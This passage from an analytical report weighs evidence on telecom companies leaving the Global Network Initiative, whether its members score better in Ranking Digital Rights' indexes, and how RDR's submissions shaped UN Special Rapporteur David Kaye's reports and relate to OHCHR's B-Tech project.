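Ndiwalana argues, plausibly, that leaving GNI makes it harder for civil society to reach the companies and for the companies to resist governments. The essay's title also suggests that companies are leaving to facilitate government demands, but the essay's evidence is about how close phone companies are to governments, not why any of them left. The timing and ownership do not fit that motive very well either. Saudi Arabia bought its large stake in Telefónica in 2023, the year after the company left GNI, and Telenor has stayed although the Norwegian state is its majority shareholder.

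A simpler possibility is that some companies no longer think membership is worth the work, especially when European law also requires them to do due diligence. Vodafone's explanation is consistent with this, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is right. GNI's decision to accept evidence from mandatory audits should reduce the duplicated work.

GNI has also lost members who found it too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights resigned in February 2016, the same week GNI announced that seven telecommunications companies would become observers. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called the agreement with the companies premature and wrote that GNI lacked the resources, staff and governance structures it needed.

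GNI is still growing overall. It reached 125 members in 2025, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026), and the network equipment and software company AppLogic Networks joined in November 2026. Ndiwalana concedes that the departures are not yet a full-blown trend.

RDR's ranking does little to discourage companies from leaving GNI. In June 2026, months after it left, MTN (2026) celebrated its second place in the ranking as a milestone in its efforts to protect digital rights. That place rested partly on credit for its GNI membership, and América Móvil was only about a point behind.

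### Do GNI members score better?

GNI members appear to score higher in RDR's rankings. In the 2026 telecommunications ranking, the three members average 39 points and the nine non-members 32. The top three companies in RDR's 2025 ranking of digital platforms, Microsoft (50%), Alphabet (49%) and Meta (47%), all belong to GNI. Google and Meta completed GNI assessments in 2025. Microsoft's fourth-cycle assessment falls before that ranking and its fifth-cycle assessment after it.

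Membership earns a company only a few points. Partial credit on the first element of G5 adds about 17 points to that indicator. If a GNI assessment also earned full credit on G4a's two elements about outside assurance and accreditation, it would add 200/11, or about 18 points, to G4a. Together, those 35 points would add roughly three points to the governance score, which has eleven indicators, and about 0.6 to a total based on all 58. Vodafone's governance score fell by three points between 2022 and 2026, though its departure from GNI may not account for the whole drop.

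So direct credit explains less than one point of a gap of more than six. Geography explains much more. The four lowest-scoring companies are from the Gulf, India and Malaysia, and none is a member. The median score is 38 for both members and non-members. Among the five European companies, the members, Orange and Telenor, average 37, which is lower than the average of 45 for Telefónica, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone. Telefónica accounts for most of that difference, so averages of so few companies are weak evidence.

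Telefónica came first with 57 points and no credit for membership, so a company does not have to be in GNI to do well. However, it was a full member from March 2017 until 2022 and may have kept policies it developed there. The five companies that have belonged to GNI at some point average 42 points, against 28 for the other seven. Membership may have helped raise their scores, but the gap could also exist because the companies that joined already cared about these rights, as RDR suspected in 2015.

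Following the same company over time gives a little evidence of whether GNI membership raises RDR scores. Telefónica rose from 33 points in 2017 to 57 in 2019, its first two years as a full member, which is consistent with a benefit from GNI. Vodafone joined on the same day but rose only from 48 to 52. MTN's score was already rising before it joined, from 16 in 2019 to 23 in 2020, even though most companies' scores fell that year. Orange's score stagnated for several years while it was a member, then rose nearly nine points in 2026, largely because of new advertising policies, a subject GNI does not cover.

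The early editions are even weaker evidence. When the first RDR Index appeared in 2015, GNI's best-known company members were American internet companies. The big telecommunications companies became observers only in February 2016 (Global Network Initiative, 2016), so any comparison of members with non-members in 2015 is also a comparison between industries and countries. Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone became full members on 28 March 2017 (Global Network Initiative, 2017), so any effect of GNI on their scores in that year's index would come mostly from their time as observers.

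On this evidence, GNI members tend to disclose more than the average company, but GNI is probably not the main reason. MTN's withdrawal from GNI may provide a better test. RDR has announced that its next assessment will take the withdrawal into account, and MTN will lose some points automatically. If MTN's disclosure about government demands, which GNI used to examine, also gets worse, that would be much stronger evidence that membership had made a difference.

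## What RDR contributed to the Special Rapporteur and to B-Tech

RDR also gives its findings to the people at the UN who interpret the UNGPs. The clearest record is three reports by David Kaye, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, which cited RDR in 2016, 2017 and 2018. RDR's dealings with B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, are much harder to document.

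### How a Special Rapporteur's report is made

The Human Rights Council appoints Special Rapporteurs to investigate a subject or a country. WUNRN's *UN Special Rapporteur on the right to freedom of expression* (2017), a reposted UN press release, describes them as unpaid, independent of any government and not UN staff. Their recommendations are not binding. A company can ignore them, as can a government unless a treaty it has ratified already requires the same thing.

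For his 2018 report on how governments and platforms restrict what users post, Kaye announced a study of search and social media companies, including visits to them (UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, concept note, 2017). He then invited written evidence by 20 December 2017 and said he would publish every submission unless a contributor other than a state asked him not to (UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, *Content Regulation in the Digital Age*, 2017).

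Kaye visited the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit and Twitter and talked to several other companies. He also consulted civil society groups in Bangkok and Geneva, and held online discussions with experts in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) counts 50 submissions, 21 of them from states, but the annex, the UN Human Rights Council's *Overview of Submissions Received in Preparation of A/HRC/38/35* (2018), lists 56. The report is dated 6 April 2018, and Kaye was due to present to the Council on 19 June.

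RDR was therefore one of many contributors, and a mention in an annex is by itself weak evidence that Kaye used its work. The UN Human Rights Council's *Supplementary Materials Accompanying Annual Report A/HRC/35/22* (2017) states that the annex to Kaye's 2017 report neither endorses nor rejects what contributors wrote. The footnotes of the main reports are better evidence of what Kaye used.

### 2016: a survey of the technology sector

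Ranking Digital Rights' *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur David Kaye* is dated 29 January 2016, less than three months after the first RDR Index came out. Kaye was preparing a survey of how technology companies affect freedom of expression, and RDR had just compared 16 such companies.

RDR told the Special Rapporteur that six of the 16 companies published some kind of transparency report with data on the requests they receive to restrict content. A seventh published its first such report shortly after RDR finalised its data. These figures come from *RDR’s Comments to the UN on the ICT Sector’s Role*, RDR's summary of its submission.

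RDR had also found that companies oversaw privacy more carefully than freedom of expression. Kakao of South Korea, which did well in the ranking overall, disclosed that its executives and managers oversaw privacy, but RDR's researchers found no similar disclosure about expression. Twitter, Bharti Airtel and América Móvil had whistleblower programmes that clearly covered privacy, but RDR found no evidence that they covered expression. Vodafone's impact assessments seemed more thorough on privacy than on expression.

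Ranking Digital Rights acknowledged that the law often limits what a company can publish. Chinese secrecy laws prohibit disclosure of government requests to restrict content. Indian law prevents companies from disclosing specific requests but lets them publish totals. In Malaysia, the Official Secrets Act may cover some requests, though local lawyers told RDR it was unrealistic to think the Act covered all of them. RDR concluded that companies can take some steps wherever they operate.

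Kaye used very little of this. His report omits both the figure of six companies and the comparison with privacy. *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2016) lists RDR among the contributors and refers to its work in two other places. First, Kaye names the RDR Index as one of several projects that add to the UNGPs, alongside GNI's principles and a European Commission guide for the sector. He says the Index evaluates companies on their "adherence" to norms on expression and privacy, which slightly overstates what it does, since RDR scores what companies disclose. Second, he cites submissions from RDR and the Center for Technology and Society on how algorithms predict users' preferences and so affect the advertisements, posts and search results they see.

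Other passages resemble RDR's submission, but Kaye credits different sources or none. Like RDR, he gives India as an example of a country that restricts disclosure, but he cites the Indian rule itself. He cites a working group of the Freedom Online Coalition and an industry body for his statement that there is much less information about government requests to remove content than about requests for user data. RDR may have drawn his attention to some of these points, but the footnotes don't show it.

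RDR also contributed indirectly, through its director, Rebecca MacKinnon. She was the first author of *Fostering Freedom Online*, a 2014 study for UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency. Kaye cites the study in three footnotes, including one on what an internet intermediary is. In 2016 he arguably got as much from MacKinnon's earlier research as from the ranking.

### 2017: phone companies and internet providers

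The next report dealt with the companies that connect people to the internet. Freedex's *Submissions Received*, a page on the website of Kaye's mandate, lists RDR and GNI among 22 contributors from civil society, academia and elsewhere. The only companies that sent submissions were Orange, Telefónica and Yahoo.

RDR's main contribution was a finding about GNI. Citing page 5 of RDR's submission, Kaye (2017) wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that membership of GNI or the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue "coincides with companies' human rights performance". The Dialogue was a group of phone companies and equipment makers concerned with expression and privacy. The finding came from the 2015 RDR Index, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *UN expert says companies must do more to advance freedom of expression*.

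Ranking Digital Rights and Kaye describe this finding slightly differently. Ranking Digital Rights wrote that membership often went with "greater institutional commitments" to human rights. Kaye's term, "performance", is broader, and a ranking of published policies can't establish it. He was right to write "coincides", which does not imply that membership was the cause. He used the finding to support advice that companies should bring outside experts into their due diligence. The advice doesn't depend on the finding, since the UNGPs already call for consultation.

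Kaye also cites RDR's submission on what companies should disclose, such as how long they keep data, how they manage network traffic, and whether they buy or sell technology for filtering and interception. This list is closer to RDR's indicators in its level of detail. But in the same paragraph he also asks for a summary of the main findings of a company's due diligence, which RDR does not ask for.

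The industry's influence on this report was greater than RDR's. Kaye cites the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue's submission in more than ten footnotes. He also writes that his guidance on handling government demands "benefited greatly" from that submission and from GNI's implementation guidelines. This makes sense, because phone companies have direct experience of dealing with shutdown orders.

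### 2018: how platforms enforce their own rules

RDR had more to offer on the third subject. Its indicators covered how companies removed content under their own terms of service as well as at the request of governments. *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression and Opinion* (Ullman, Reed and MacKinnon, 2017) organised the evidence under transparency, impact assessment, and grievance and remedy. RDR made a recommendation on each in its *RDR Submission to 2018 Human Rights Council Study on Content Regulation*.

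Kaye made recommendations on the same three subjects:

| Subject | RDR's recommendation | Kaye's recommendation | Whom Kaye cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose how decisions to restrict content are made, with data on restrictions of every kind | Disclose this too, and build up a "case law" of example decisions | RDR, on how little companies disclose |
| Impact assessment | Assess the rules on content, their enforcement and private flagging | Assess these rules, as well as news feeds, automation, new features and entry into new markets | RDR, on the gap in companies' practice; UN Principle 17; his own 2017 report |
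| Remedy | Set up effective ways to complain and obtain redress, with governments helping to develop them | Offer appeals and remedies, possibly through an independent "social media council" | UN Principle 22; the campaign group ARTICLE 19, on the council |

RDR's evidence mattered most on transparency. Kaye wrote that "the leading review of Internet transparency", by which he meant RDR's, had found that companies disclose least about how they make and carry out their private rules. He also drew on RDR to report that disclosure about content removed under the terms of service at private parties' request was "incredibly low". Elsewhere he directly cited the 2017 RDR Index as evidence that companies do not consistently explain how they respond to government requests.

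Ranking Digital Rights' *UN Human Rights Council report on platform content regulation* said that Kaye had called the RDR Index the leading review. That is a reasonable reading, but the footnote cites page 4 of RDR's submission rather than the Index, so Kaye was quoting RDR's own summary of its ranking. He names RDR only in the footnote and doesn't compare its ranking with any other review, so the phrase is a compliment rather than the result of an evaluation.

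RDR made a narrower contribution on impact assessment. It found that several companies had committed to due diligence on government demands, but that it was unclear whether they examined the risks of their own rules in the same way. Kaye cites this finding in the same footnote as UN Principle 17, under which companies should assess their effects on people's rights.

The main report does not cite RDR on remedy. The annex mentions RDR's view that complaint procedures should cover a wide range of complaints, and RDR's example of South Korea, where companies must offer an appeal when they remove content over a defamation claim. Kaye modelled his most distinctive proposal, the social media council, on the press councils that hear complaints about newspapers, not on RDR's work.

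The shared structure of the two documents is weak evidence of influence. The UNGPs already cover all three subjects, so anyone applying them to social media would probably arrive at the same headings. The overlap in advice to governments is also weak evidence. RDR noted that many of Kaye's recommendations to states overlapped with its own from 2018, including that governments should publish their requests to companies. RDR had argued for this in its submission, but other contributors also wanted more openness, and Kaye does not credit RDR with the idea.

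Counting footnotes may also miss some of RDR's influence, because a researcher who reads a submission may remember its argument and later cite a better-known source. But on the available evidence, RDR gave Kaye facts about what companies failed to disclose, and he judged the companies by standards from human rights law and the UNGPs. Without RDR, he could have written much the same recommendations, but he would have had a harder time showing that the problem was widespread, because he could visit only a few companies and RDR had applied the same questions to 22.

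### After Kaye

Irene Khan succeeded Kaye in 2020 and has continued to report on technology companies. She received 59 written contributions for a 2025 report on elections, according to the UN Human Rights Council. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* describes a June 2026 report on how governments, platforms and AI companies affect freedom of expression. These subjects are close to RDR's, but it is unclear whether Khan has used its work as Kaye did.

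### B-Tech and the UN human rights office

OHCHR, the UN human rights office, started B-Tech in 2019 to explain what the UNGPs mean for technology companies. B-Tech's remit is wider than Kaye's was because it covers all human rights. After consulting companies, civil society and others on the project's scope, OHCHR chose four subjects: business models, due diligence, remedy, and the mix of laws and other measures that states should use.

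B-Tech began publishing guidance papers on these subjects in 2020. The papers on due diligence emphasize what customers do with a product after they buy it. Those on remedy explain how a company's own complaints procedure fits with courts and regulators. In November 2023 B-Tech added papers on generative AI, one of which goes through established human rights and describes how the technology could harm each.

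RDR does not appear to have made a formal submission to B-Tech. Its staff may have attended meetings or commented on drafts, but there is no clear record of it. It is also unclear whether RDR presented its findings to the consultation on applying the UNGPs to technology companies, which OHCHR held in March 2022 at the Human Rights Council's request, though this was an obvious occasion to do so.

RDR published its draft standards for generative AI shortly before B-Tech published its papers, and both bodies wanted companies to assess risks and provide remedies. But the similar wording and the timing are not strong evidence that either influenced the other, because both were working from the same UN text at a time when many organisations were writing about chatbots.

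B-Tech and RDR differ in how they handle business models, including those based on targeted advertising. In *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2020), B-Tech treats the collection of large amounts of personal data as one of several commercial practices that can put people's rights at risk. It expects a company's leaders to examine whether the way the company makes money contributes to harm and to act on what they find, but it doesn't tell them which settings to choose. RDR also expects companies to assess the risks of targeted advertising, and it expects them to turn such advertising off by default.

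A social network that studies its advertising, limits the use of sensitive data and then leaves targeting on by default could plausibly argue that it had followed B-Tech's guidance. RDR would give it credit for disclosing the assessment but none for the default setting. RDR's rule is easier for an outsider to check and harder for a company to satisfy with a well-written explanation. But B-Tech's approach can cover problems for which RDR has no indicator, such as a delivery company that makes its money by using an algorithm to manage workers who lack ordinary labour protections.
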